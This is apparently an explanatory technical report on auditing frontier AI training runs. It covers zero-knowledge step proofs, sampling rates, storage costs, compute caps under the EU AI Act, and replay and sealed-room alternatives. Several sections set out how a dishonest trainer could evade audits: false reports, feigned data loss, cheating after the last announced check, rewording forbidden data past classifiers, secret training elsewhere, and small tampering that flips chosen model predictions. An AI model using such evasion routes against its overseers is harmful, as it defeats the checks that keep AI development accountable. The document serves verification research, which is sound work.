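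When the trainer used a learning rate four times too high, the auditor needed 19 samples for a 90 per cent chance of selecting a deviating step, compared with 74 under random sampling. When the trainer skipped updates, the auditor needed 92 samples in two of three runs and 33 in the third. A trainer can also report false values that look normal. An auditor should therefore choose a large share of its sample at random and treat the reports as a supplement.

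All these prices are for steps of 2,048 tokens. For a step of 16 million tokens, with separate commitments to the partial gradients, a full-step proof costs about $42,000, and 1,000 would cost $42 million. The price of forward challenges rises much less.

### During the run or after it

An auditor that checks during the run can catch cheating early. If it samples 1,000 steps spread over the run and 1 per cent of all steps deviate, it finds the first deviating step after 100 samples on average, a tenth of the way through. An auditor that waits until the end finds out only when the model is finished and perhaps in use. But a later audit gives the trainer no feedback during the run, and the auditor can ask new questions as long as the trainer still has the data to answer them.

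The difficulty is storage. To answer a challenge, the trainer needs the snapshot from just before the chosen step, but under the proposal it keeps only the last 100. At the speed Meta reached, a step of 16 million tokens takes about six seconds, so 100 snapshots cover only ten minutes. With the one-second steps that Peigné and colleagues assume, they cover less than two. A full-step proof takes seven hours, and even at Meta's speed the trainer would overwrite all its snapshots about 40 times in that period. It must therefore set aside the snapshots it needs as soon as it knows which steps were sampled, or be able to recreate them.

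Peigné and colleagues describe an audit by *windows* for the first case. Both sides divide the run into windows, such as 100 steps each, and treat every window as a small run of its own:

1. Before the window starts, the auditor commits to a seed for it, or both sides agree on a source of public randomness.
2. When the window ends, a signed certificate freezes its part of the record and states the sampling rule and the deadlines.
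3. The auditor reveals the seed, and the trainer sets aside the snapshots for the selected steps.
4. The trainer may delete the other snapshots, but it must keep the selected ones until it has delivered the proofs.

The trainer must keep one finished window while it fills the next, so it needs room for about 200 snapshots rather than 100. Nguyen and colleagues use the same principle with one window per epoch (a full pass through the data). In their tests, this needed 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every snapshot until the end.

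They also warn that if the auditor announces a fixed number of checks for the whole run and reveals them window by window, the trainer can count them and cheat after the last one without being caught. With ten checks placed at random, the last falls on average 91 per cent of the way through the run, which leaves the trainer the final 9 per cent of the steps without any risk.

To avoid this, the auditor can give every step the same independent chance of selection. With a chance of 1 per cent per step, a trainer that deviates in 1,000 steps escapes detection with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is again 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. The trainer learns after each window whether it was caught, but the next deviation is just as risky as the first. Peigné and colleagues caution that their proof for a single freeze at the end doesn't automatically apply to windows, which need their own analysis of timing and deadlines.

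For an audit after the run, the trainer can keep full checkpoints at longer intervals and recompute the steps in between. *OPEN-1B* (2026) shows this with a language model whose developers published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun any step of its pre-training on an ordinary computer and get the same bits. To make this work across different kinds of hardware, the developers used matrix products that run several times slower than usual, and they trained on far fewer tokens than comparable projects.

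Recomputing takes time even on the original hardware. In the main test by Xia and colleagues, the trainer fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and saved a checkpoint every five. The auditor sampled ten steps to check and found a false report at the eighth. By then it had rerun 34 steps and spent 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the whole training run. Loading a checkpoint took about a tenth of a second and rerunning each step about 3.6 seconds, so nearly all the time went into the reruns.

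For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the choice of what to store matters more than the price of many proofs. The following figures assume 975,000 steps, 5.67 terabytes for a full snapshot and the proposal's storage price of about $617 per terabyte per year:

| Method | Storage | Storage cost per year | Average cost of rerunning up to a sampled step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of 100 steps, two kept at a time | 1.1 petabytes | $700,000 | $54 |
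| Every snapshot until the end | 5,500 petabytes | $3.4 billion | $54 |
| A checkpoint every 100 steps | 55 petabytes | $34 million | $2,700 |
| A checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 5.5 petabytes | $3.4 million | $27,000 |

The proposal's prices for challenges leave out the cost of reruns. Rerunning from a checkpoint 50 steps earlier adds $2,700 per challenge, which hardly matters for a full-step proof but would add up to $27 million over 10,000 one-operation challenges. Those challenges are therefore cheap only if the trainer has the snapshot at hand. Even then, rerunning a whole step costs more than the $12 proof, so the auditor should ask about a single portion of 2,048 tokens where that is enough.

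This favours auditing by window. An auditor who also wants to ask questions years later could have the trainer keep sparse checkpoints and use them only for a few full-step proofs.

With windows, the trainer doesn't have to finish its proofs during the run. On 1,024 GPUs, 1,000 full-step proofs would take 292 days, more than four times as long as the training. The trainer could store the selected snapshots and produce the proofs afterwards, or use about 4,500 GPUs to keep pace with training. The $326,000 mix would take less than a week on 1,024 GPUs.

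### When the trainer has no answer

Peigné and colleagues propose that the auditor reject the run if the trainer can't open a selected entry, delivers a proof late, or withdraws after learning which entries were selected. If the auditor drew a replacement instead, a trainer could always pass by falsely claiming to have lost the snapshot of any deviating step that was selected.

Excusing a limited number of missing answers is almost as bad. Suppose 1 per cent of all steps deviate, and the auditor checks 1,000 steps and excuses up to ten missing answers. The sample contains ten deviating steps on average, and the trainer can claim a disk failure for each. The trainer passes whenever the sample contains ten or fewer, so the chance of missing the deviation rises from 0.004 per cent with no excuses to about 58 per cent.

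*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes the same distinction. An operator that can't produce the data behind a commitment fails outright. If it produces the data but the recomputation gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because a technical fault could be the cause.

The strict rule puts the risk of lost data on the trainer, which can guard against it by keeping a second copy of the two stored windows. That would cost another $700,000 a year. A trainer that keeps occasional checkpoints can also rebuild a lost snapshot by rerunning the steps that led to it, if it does so before the deadline.

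## The ex-ante attestation: fixing limits before the run and checking them during it

Regulators often want to know only whether a training run stayed within a limit. In an ex-ante attestation, the trainer adds its limits to the opening commitment, and every step proof compares a running total with them. This requires almost no work beyond the step proofs, but it's only as reliable as the genesis proof, the step proofs and the network anchor.

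### How a limit enters the record

Peigné and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Example | What the auditor has the claim checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | At most 10²⁵ operations, or a maximum number of steps, tokens or GPU-hours | The training specification and the length of the public record |
| Procedure | Ordinary pre-training only, with no reinforcement learning | The operations listed in the specification |
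| Data content | A public classifier flags less than 1 per cent of the dataset | A random sample of the dataset |

A limit on something that exists only at the end of training, such as a benchmark score, can't be checked during the run, so the trainer would have to prove that the finished model meets it.

The trainer writes the claims in a machine-readable list and includes its hash in the opening commitment:

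commitment = H( H(specification) ‖ root of the starting weights ‖ root of the dataset ‖ H(claims) )

The limits are public, while the specification stays private. For a cap on computation, each step proof then includes an addition and a comparison:

total after step *t* = total after step *t* − 1 + operations in step *t*

total after step *t* ≤ cap

Suppose the trainer of a model like Llama 3.1 405B commits to a cap of 10²⁵ operations and uses 16 million tokens per step. At six operations per weight per token, one step takes

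6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁶ = 3.888 × 10¹⁹ operations

| Step | Running total | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.888 × 10¹⁹ | Yes |
| 100,000 | 3.888 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 257,201 | 9.99997 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 257,202 | 1.000001 × 10²⁵ | No |

The trainer can therefore prove at most 257,201 steps, which cover about 4.1 trillion tokens. Meta trained the real model on 15.6 trillion, so that run would have reached the cap about a quarter of the way through.

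Both sides also have to agree on what counts as an operation. The factor of six leaves out the comparison of tokens with each other in attention. Counting it adds about 4 per cent to the total for this model with sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the last permitted step comes about 10,000 steps earlier.

### Why the check is almost free

Peigné and colleagues estimate that the addition and comparison take fewer than 100 constraints per step, compared with 2.6 × 10¹³ for a full-step proof. At their assumed proving speed, proving these two operations for a million steps would take one GPU less than two minutes and cost about six cents.

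The low effort required is misleading because the check only adds up declared work. If the specification were public, the auditor could calculate the total by hand, multiplying the operations per step by the number of steps. The proof is needed only because the specification is private, and it doesn't show that the GPUs followed the specification.

The auditor needs the genesis proof and the step proofs to confirm the model's size, and the network anchor to count the steps.

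The proposal makes the running total public, so the auditor can subtract one total from the next to get the exact number of operations per step. Anyone who also knows the batch size can then work out the number of weights fairly precisely. A trainer that objects to this could keep the total private and prove only that it is below the cap.

### A running total with missing steps

According to Peigné and colleagues, the auditor accepts a cumulative proof only if all earlier steps respected the limit. This would be true if every step had a proof that built on the one before, but in the protocol they analyse, the trainer proves only a sample of steps. If the auditor picks step 40,000, the checker adds that step's operations to the total after step 39,999, which nobody has proved. The links of the public record don't contain that total either, so a dishonest trainer could supply a lower one.

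For computation this is easy to fix. The specification determines the number of operations in each step, so the checker can calculate the total from the specification and the step number. After step 39,999 in the example, the total must be 39,999 × 3.888 × 10¹⁹, or about 1.56 × 10²⁴. If the batch grows during the run, the specification contains the schedule and the checker adds up the stages. The auditor then needs only the true number of steps, which it can find by counting them on the network.

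Proving every step would close the gap for all kinds of claim. Peigné and colleagues list this as a future upgrade, in which each proof also confirms the previous one. At their price of $14,000 a step, proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Proving 975,000 steps of 16 million tokens each, at the corrected price of $42,000 a step, would cost about $41 billion.

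### Claims about procedure and data

An auditor can have the trainer prove once that the specification contains no reinforcement learning. To check that the trainer kept to the specification, the auditor again has to sample the recorded steps. If undeclared reinforcement learning takes up 0.1 per cent of those steps, 1,000 full-step proofs will miss it 37 per cent of the time. Sampling can't detect any reinforcement learning the trainer does after the record ends.

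Claims about data are harder to check. The specification doesn't determine how many harmful documents a batch contains, so the checker can't calculate a running total of them. Instead, the auditor draws random entries from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves what a public classifier makes of each. Peigné and colleagues propose Hoeffding's inequality to draw a conclusion from the sample. If the auditor tests *n* entries, then

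chance that the observed share is too low by ε or more ≤ e^(−2*n*ε²)

Suppose the trainer claims that the classifier flags less than 1 per cent of the dataset, and it flags 0.5 per cent of the sample. Then ε is 0.005, and the auditor needs about 92,000 entries for 99 per cent confidence using Hoeffding's inequality. The Chernoff bound needs only about 3,000, because it is tighter for small shares like this one.

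The price depends on the classifier. One with 100 million weights performs about 2 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds to process 2,048 tokens. If each multiply-add takes 90 constraints, a complete proof would cost about $10,000 per entry, or $31 million for 3,000 entries. But the classifier doesn't have to reproduce the arithmetic of a training run, so the auditor can choose one that uses fixed-point numbers. At the speed of zkLLM, which also uses them, proving 3,000 entries would cost about $1,300 even for a classifier with 13 billion weights.

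Even a correct proof of this kind leaves three gaps. It covers only the committed dataset, so the trainer may feed other text into the run, which the auditor can detect only by sampling training steps. The trainer can also reword forbidden material so that the classifier doesn't recognise it, which Peigné and colleagues call semantic smuggling. Finally, checking a sample can't prove that the dataset contains no forbidden material. If 0.001 per cent of a 15.6-trillion-token dataset is forbidden, that is 156 million tokens, and a sample of 3,000 random entries will miss all of it 97 per cent of the time.

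A small violation also matters more for data than for computation. An extra 0.001 per cent of computation hardly changes a model, whereas 156 million tokens about making pathogens might. Peigné and colleagues expect claims about data content and detailed claims about procedure to need closer to 500 full-step proofs, which would cost $7 million. They expect this because violations of these claims, unlike undeclared computation, don't show up in the structure of the run.

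### How undeclared computation would show

A trainer who secretly exceeds a cap on computation has to understate the model's size, the amount of data or the number of steps. Peigné and colleagues describe a test for each that takes few resources.

If a trainer uses wider layers than it declared and commits those weights, opening one of them at genesis fails. The shape of the Merkle tree over the starting weights depends on the size of the weight matrices, so the wider model's weights sit at different positions in the tree. A more careful trainer would commit a smaller set of weights and use the wider model only after genesis. Nearly every matrix product would then disagree with the committed weights, so a proof of a single later step would expose the change.

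Suppose the trainer declares 126 layers but uses 140. The record ends with the output of layer 126, but the loss comes from layer 140, so a checker that calculates the loss from the recorded output gets a different result. The gradient entering layer 126 is also wrong, and traffic between the machines rises by about 11 per cent. Peigné and colleagues say a single challenge is enough to reveal any of these discrepancies. But a challenge about one of the lower layers could still pass, so the auditor should choose one that includes the top of the model.

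**More data.** If the trainer uses α times as much data as it committed, a share 1 − 1/α of the steps contains undeclared text. The auditor picks *Q* steps at random and asks the trainer to open the first layer's input and match it to the dataset. Each opening has a 1/α chance of landing on a step with declared data, so

chance of detection = 1 − α^(−*Q*)

| Data used, relative to the declared amount | Share of steps with undeclared data | Openings for 99% detection |
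|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 90% | 2 |
| 2 times | 50% | 7 |
| 1.1 times | 9% | 49 |
| 1.01 times | 1% | 463 |

The first three rows are from Peigné and colleagues, and the last follows from the same formula.

This test is of limited use for checking a compute cap, because the auditor can open only steps that are in the public record, and the running total already counts those. If the trainer leaves extra steps out of the record, the auditor has to find them on the network.

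The trainer could also keep the number of steps the same and secretly double the batch. With fully sharded data parallelism, the machines exchange weights and gradients, whose size doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so traffic volume could look normal. But the weight update would be wrong, because it would include gradients from undeclared text. A $14,000 proof of a single microbatch doesn't check the complete update, so the auditor would need a $42,000 proof of the whole batch. One such proof is enough to catch a trainer that doubles every batch. If the trainer doubles only one batch in ten, which adds 10 per cent to the computation, a 99 per cent chance of catching it requires 44 proofs, at a total cost of $1.8 million.

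Timing offers a cheaper check. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer may estimate its computation from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

At the speed Meta achieved, about 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 16,384 H100s take 17.7 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. Doubling the batches would extend the run to 35 days. If the network anchor records the time of each message, the trainer would have to explain the delay. It could claim that its chips were running slowly, so the delay could raise suspicion but not prove excess computation. An auditor could rule out excess computation from timing alone only if the run took less than 7.1 days, the minimum for 10²⁵ operations at the chips' peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

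The anchor can check for extra training steps because the machines have to exchange data at every step. It counts the steps and compares the total with the length of the record. Peigné and colleagues describe this as comparing two whole numbers, with no proof required. In practice, the numbers will differ even for an honest trainer, because when a machine fails, the trainer goes back to a snapshot and repeats some steps. The trainer would have to log every restart, and the auditor would need a way to tell a real restart from an excuse for extra training. The count also misses steps that take place on connections the anchor can't see.

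### The $15,000 to $25,000 audit

Peigné and colleagues estimate that auditing a compute cap alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000, which covers a genesis proof, about ten openings of the input data and the comparison of step counts. They compare this with the $7 million to $14 million budget for auditing a trainer that may cheat in any way.

Ten openings catch a doubling of the data 99.9 per cent of the time, but 10 per cent extra only 61 per cent of the time. A somewhat larger audit would cover the weaknesses above:

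| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| Genesis proof with data for all 128 groups of GPUs | $14,500 |
| 49 openings of the input data, at $12 each | $600 |
| Rerunning those 49 steps from stored snapshots | $2,600 |
| One step proof covering a whole batch of 16 million tokens | $42,000 |
| Counting the steps on the network | About zero, once the anchor is in place |
| Total | About $60,000 |

The trainer's preparations cost much more. At the same price per operation as the $100 million run, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $26 million, and preparing it for proof would add $0.5 million to $2.6 million. A trainer that promises only a compute cap still has to pay nearly all of the preparation cost.

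Peigné and colleagues keep the multi-million-dollar budget as their default for two reasons. Nobody has yet worked out the smallest deviation that would benefit a cheating trainer, and the answer could change their case for the cheap tests. The tests also don't apply to claims about data or procedure.

### The legal threshold a cap could serve

The clearest legal use for a compute cap is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems but left this threshold unchanged.

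Under Article 52 of the same European Union law, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total computation they will use before the main pre-training run begins, since they have to reserve computing capacity in advance. A developer should notify the Commission at that point if its estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise keep monitoring the computation it uses during training and for the rest of the model's life. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

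The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent, so a developer may estimate 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith but use 10²⁵. A running total would replace this estimate with an exact count for pre-training and show which day the run crossed the threshold. The date matters because a cluster as fast as Meta's performs another 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations in two weeks.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. However, the Commission's guidelines accept a documented estimate and don't require cryptographic proof.

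Crossing the threshold is legal but brings extra duties, including model evaluations, reports of serious incidents and adequate cybersecurity. A trainer that changes its plans during a run should therefore be able to raise its cap, provided it publishes the new cap and notifies the Commission before crossing the old one. Otherwise, a lawful change of plan would look like a broken promise.

The threshold may also change. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold's amount of computation in 2024. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold the following year. The Commission can raise it by a delegated act, without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission still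 hadn't committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. A cap of 10²⁵ is most useful to smaller developers who want to show that the extra duties don't apply to them, because developers of the largest models have no reason to claim that they are below it.

### What the running total leaves out

The legal threshold covers more computation than the running total does. The following table compares the Commission's guidelines with the present protocol:

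| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵? | In the running total? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pre-training steps | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier training of the starting weights | Yes | No |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training | Yes | No |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model | Yes | No |
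| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Evaluations, failed experiments and training of reward models | No | No |
| Repeating part of the forward pass to save memory | No | Only if the specification counts it |

Under the guidelines, a developer that trains a smaller model to imitate a parent model also does not have to count the computation used to train the parent.

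Because of the omissions, a cap on pre-training should be well below the legal threshold. Suppose a trainer expects to use 10²⁴ operations to generate data and 1.5 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. If it caps pre-training at 10²⁵, it can comply with the cap and still use 1.25 × 10²⁵ in total. To keep the total to 10²⁵, the cap would have to be 7.5 × 10²⁴, and the auditor would still have to trust the trainer's estimate of the other 2.5 × 10²⁴.

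Earlier training is the easiest omission to fix, because the trainer can prove that it derived the starting weights from a random seed. If training starts from a model with an audited record, the auditor adds that model's total. A developer that modifies another company's model becomes legally responsible for the result as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. If the original model carries systemic risk and its computation is unknown, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. A cap of 3.3 × 10²⁴ could show that a developer stayed below this limit, if its further training took the same form as pre-training.

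The protocol doesn't yet cover later reinforcement learning. An auditor can compare the released weights with the last root in the public record, and a mismatch shows that the weights changed after pre-training. But most honest developers keep training after that point, so the two would rarely match, and a mismatch doesn't show how much computation the later training took.

Work on other clusters is the most serious omission. A trainer could train a better copy of the model elsewhere and load its weights between two recorded steps. The model size, data and step count would all match the declaration, and only one weight update in the record would be false. Even 1,000 full-step proofs would almost certainly miss it. The sudden improvement in the loss would be harder to hide. An auditor could require the loss for every step, require proofs for a random sample of those figures, and demand a full-step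 proof wherever the loss drops sharply.

To rule out secret training, the auditor would have to check the other clusters too. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols for checking that a data centre isn't training a frontier model, without exposing its confidential work. The protocols test for compartmentalization, which the paper argues inference workloads naturally have and frontier training workloads necessarily lack. An auditor would have to run such a check at every large data centre available to the trainer, including rented ones.

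## Other ways to check a training run

Most of the cost of the three proofs comes from keeping the weights and data secret. Proving a step of 16 million tokens costs about $42,000, while rerunning it on ordinary GPUs costs about $54. An auditor who may see the weights and data can therefore check a run for far less, and so can an auditor who only wants to know how well the finished model performs. Cryptographers have also built proofs that cover every step of a run, though so far only for small models or light fine-tuning.

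### Rerunning steps in the open

The simplest alternative keeps the commitments and the random sampling but drops the zero-knowledge proof. The trainer gives the auditor the snapshot and the batch for each selected step. The auditor reruns the step and compares the result with the public record. If the trainer has made its arithmetic repeatable, the two must match bit for bit.

This check is stricter than a step proof because a rerun checks every number in the step instead of a sample of entries. Undeclared text in a single microbatch would change the new weights, so the auditor would notice. Replay should also work for mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which the zero-knowledge design doesn't yet cover, as long as the trainer can repeat those computations exactly.

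In return, the auditor sees the whole model, because each full snapshot contains it. Few companies would give a regulator that access, let alone a foreign government.

Replay is older than the zero-knowledge proposals for frontier models. In proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme by Jia and colleagues, the verifier accepts a rerun if its weights are close enough to the logged ones. Proof-of-training-data, a 2023 scheme by Choi and colleagues, added a test that takes less compute. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier can check each snapshot for this effect on the data that the log names. Researchers later found that a dishonest trainer could forge records that passed early replay schemes.

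*OVIG* is a 2026 attempt to make replay robust without requiring identical arithmetic. It is for customers who pay an outside company to fine-tune a model. The company is the trainer, and a committee acts as the auditor. Before the run, the customer publishes the starting model, the data, the training rules and a tolerance for small differences. The trainer saves a snapshot at regular intervals, such as every 2,000 steps, and commits to all of them when it has finished. Public randomness then selects some of the intervals, and each committee member checks them as follows:

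1. The member loads the snapshot at the start of the interval and reruns the steps on its own GPU.
2. It computes two gradients on the same batch, one from the weights its rerun produced and one from the trainer's next snapshot.
3. It compares the two gradients and accepts the interval if the differences stay within the tolerance.

Suppose a model with one weight predicts that weight times the input. The rerun ends with a weight of 2.9, and the trainer's snapshot has 2.9001. On an example with input 3 and right answer 9, the gradients are −0.9 and −0.8991, so they differ by 0.0009. If honest reruns on various GPUs have differed by up to 0.001, the tolerance is three times that, 0.003, and the interval passes. With a snapshot of 2.91, the difference would be 0.09 and the interval would fail. For a real model, the tolerance limits the median difference, the 90th percentile and so on, because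 a large change to a few weights might barely affect an average.

The developers set their tolerances using ten types of GPU from Nvidia and AMD. They then tested four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision and altering the input. The check caught every case. They also simulated a trainer that knows the test and makes the largest change that would still pass, in order to flip chosen predictions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights:

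| Check in place | Share of chosen predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Memory test from proof-of-training-data | 86% |
| Proof-of-learning, snapshot at every step | 0% |
| Proof-of-learning, snapshot every 2,000 steps | 100% |
| *OVIG*, snapshot every 2,000 steps | 0% |

The comparison covers only the core test of each method, not the complete systems.

A tolerance can also reject honest work. The developers calibrated one on a mathematics dataset, and it rejected 1.1 per cent of honest intervals on a different dataset. At that rate, a committee that checks 25 intervals would wrongly reject about one honest run in four. Exact arithmetic avoids these false rejections, except those caused by hardware faults, but it slows down training.

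The developers estimate the cost from measurements on one GPU. They assume a run of a million steps that trains 25 million of the model's weights, with a snapshot every 2,000 steps and five committee members:

| Share of intervals checked | Extra computation | Committee's cost | Deposit the trainer must post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $12.40 | $256 |
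| 15% | 42.4% | $18.60 | $181 |

The wide spacing also cuts storage from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes.

The deposit is essential because, if the committee checks 5 per cent of the intervals, a trainer that cheats in only one of them escapes 19 times out of 20. The penalty must therefore outweigh the expected gain from cheating. A few hundred dollars may be enough for a small fine-tuning job, but by the same formula, a trainer that stood to gain $100 million would have to deposit more than $2 billion. The method therefore suits commercial outsourcing much better than a treaty, where the gain from cheating may not be measurable in money.

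The customer also has to trust that most committee members are honest and that whoever set the tolerance did so correctly. The committee sees the data and the opened snapshots, and keeping them private is left to future work. The method was tested on fine-tuning and other small training jobs, so its tolerances may not carry over to pre-training a frontier model.

### Rerunning steps in a sealed room

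The auditor doesn't need to hold the weights if the rerun takes place in a sealed room that releases only a verdict. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2026, proposes this as its tentative plan A. The institute is an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The design is for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China, and works like this:

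1. Taps on the data centre's network send the auditor fingerprints of the traffic. The trainer keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it.
2. The auditor chooses fingerprints at random and sends its choice into the sealed room over a one-way optical link.
3. The trainer feeds in the matching data. At least three small clusters, built from independently sourced parts, rerun the computation. The trainer trusts one of them, the auditor another, and a third party the last.
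4. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides receive the same copy.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but both have to trust the guards and sensors around the building and a few simple optical parts, such as fused glass fibres that split a beam of light. Either side can inspect the optical parts under a microscope. Each side can also use fast GPUs that it doesn't trust, by having a small, simple, trusted device give them the inputs but not the result the trainer claimed. This prevents a tampered GPU from copying the expected answer.

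The draft prefers the sealed room to zero-knowledge proofs mainly because proofs still take a lot of computation and nobody has yet built one that reproduces a chip's exact rounding for a language model. The sealed room could use existing parts, and the draft aims for deployment within weeks or months. The room could also run any program, so an auditor could use software to judge what a text is about, or re-examine old records with better software years later. The draft rejects a single chip that both sides trust because nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

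The draft gives no cost for the room, but its target for the whole system is less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The computing itself would be cheap. Three reruns of a 16-million-token step cost about $160, so rerunning 1,000 steps three times each would cost about $160,000 if every cluster ran as fast as the original. That assumption is optimistic, because the clusters are supposed to differ from each other, and a different chip has to imitate the original's rounding in software. That software hasn't yet been optimised for speed.

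Confidentiality is the harder problem because hardware that the auditor controls would handle the trainer's weights in readable form. According to the draft, leaking even a few bits could matter. A single deliberately wrong result from a cluster could leak one bit, so both sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. The draft also leaves open how to install the equipment, power it and feed in data securely.

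The design by Peigné and colleagues is stronger on this point, because the weights, data and training specification never enter a machine that the auditor controls. They also object to the lead time of hardware-based verification. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years to reach regulators, compared with about 36 months for a deployable proof of concept of their own design. This objection applies to new chips, such as processors that certify their own work, but not to a room full of existing computers. Their design also needs physical security, since the auditor has to guard the network anchor.

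A sealed room would currently be easier to use for checking inference than training. The draft's default taps monitor the links that carry prompts and answers in and out of a group of machines. To monitor training, the auditor would have to seal off a much larger group, possibly the entire cluster, or tap the far faster links between the GPUs.

Zero-knowledge proofs, the draft's fallback, also suit inference better than training. According to the draft, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof passed, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's answers broke the rules. At $2 per GPU-hour, each proof costs about 45 cents, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the price of proving a large training step.

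### Proving every step

Any method that samples steps may miss an incorrect one. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that removes this risk. After each step, the trainer publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof that the whole run up to that point was correct. Each proof also confirms the one before, so the auditor only has to check the last one.

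With Kaizen, the trainer in the one-weight example who published 4 instead of 3.01 after step 2 couldn't produce a valid proof of that step. Without that proof, the trainer couldn't produce a valid proof of any later step either.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested this on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. In their preprint, each step took 22 minutes to prove. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took about a tenth of a second to check, regardless of the run's length. *zkLLMPoT* cites later figures of 882 seconds per step for proving and 218 seconds for the commitment. At 882 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take more than three months.

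The auditor has to trust the cryptography and the public program that checks the proofs, but doesn't have to trust any hardware or committee. The weights and data stay secret, but the training procedure usually doesn't, because the proof or the checking program contains it, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. The design by Peigné and colleagues is meant to avoid this by keeping the training specification private.

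Later systems have made whole-run proofs more practical for fine-tuning, where the trainer changes only a small part of the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that a trainer can fold the proofs of single steps into one certificate for the whole run. In the system by Akgül and colleagues, skipping or reordering an update makes the proof fail, and the auditor sees little more than fingerprints of the data, the rules, and the first and last states. Akgül and colleagues measured proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, so a run of 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours to prove. An auditor who wants complete coverage of a modest fine-tuning job could reasonably ask for a whole-run proof instead of sampling.

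With the design by Peigné and colleagues, proving all 975,000 steps of a pre-training run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost $41 billion, and each step proof would still cover only a sample of the entries. Recomputing every multiply-add in the same way would cost about $120 million for a single microbatch of 2,048 tokens, more than the cost of the entire training run.

Kaizen can feasibly check whole matrix products because it uses exact integer arithmetic, which allows mathematical shortcuts that rounding breaks. Checking all of a frontier model's training therefore depends on finding a similar shortcut for floating-point numbers, or on training the model in a number format that doesn't need one.

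### Testing only the finished model

Some claims are about the result of training, and checking them doesn't require a record of the run. For example, a trainer may say that its model reaches a certain score, has adapted to medical text or treats two groups of people equally well.

In *zkLLMPoT*, an October 2026 system, the trainer proves such a claim without revealing the weights:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and the range of values it will accept.
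2. The trainer commits to the finished weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text and send it to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights give the reported value.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts the claim if the value is in the agreed range.

This order prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to the test. Suppose a trainer claims to have adapted a model to biomedical text. In a published experiment that the developers cite, such an adaptation lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. The auditor could set a limit of 1.1, wait for the commitment, and then pick recent biomedical papers as the test. A model without the adaptation would probably fail.

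The developers estimate from timings of single operations that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on a 512-token test text for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the result in less than half a second. The trainer needs to make the commitment only once, which takes a little over two minutes per billion weights.

At $2 per GPU-hour, testing the model with 13 billion weights on 1,000 texts would cost about $73. Testing a model with 405 billion weights on a single text would take about ten minutes of GPU time if the trend in the measurements continued, or just over an hour (about $2.30) if the time grew in proportion to the number of weights. The cost doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof contains no training steps.

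The auditor learns the model's architecture and the value of the measure, while the weights and the training data stay hidden. Like the other fixed-point systems, *zkLLMPoT* proves a statement about a rounded copy of the weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original. The auditor also needs separate evidence that the model the public uses is the one the trainer committed to.

The proof doesn't show how the trainer arrived at the weights. A model that was trained in breach of a compute cap, trained on forbidden data or obtained from another company could pass just as easily as one trained within the rules. Tests of the result can also miss deliberate tampering with a few answers. When *OVIG* manipulated an image model to give wrong answers to ten chosen inputs, the model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

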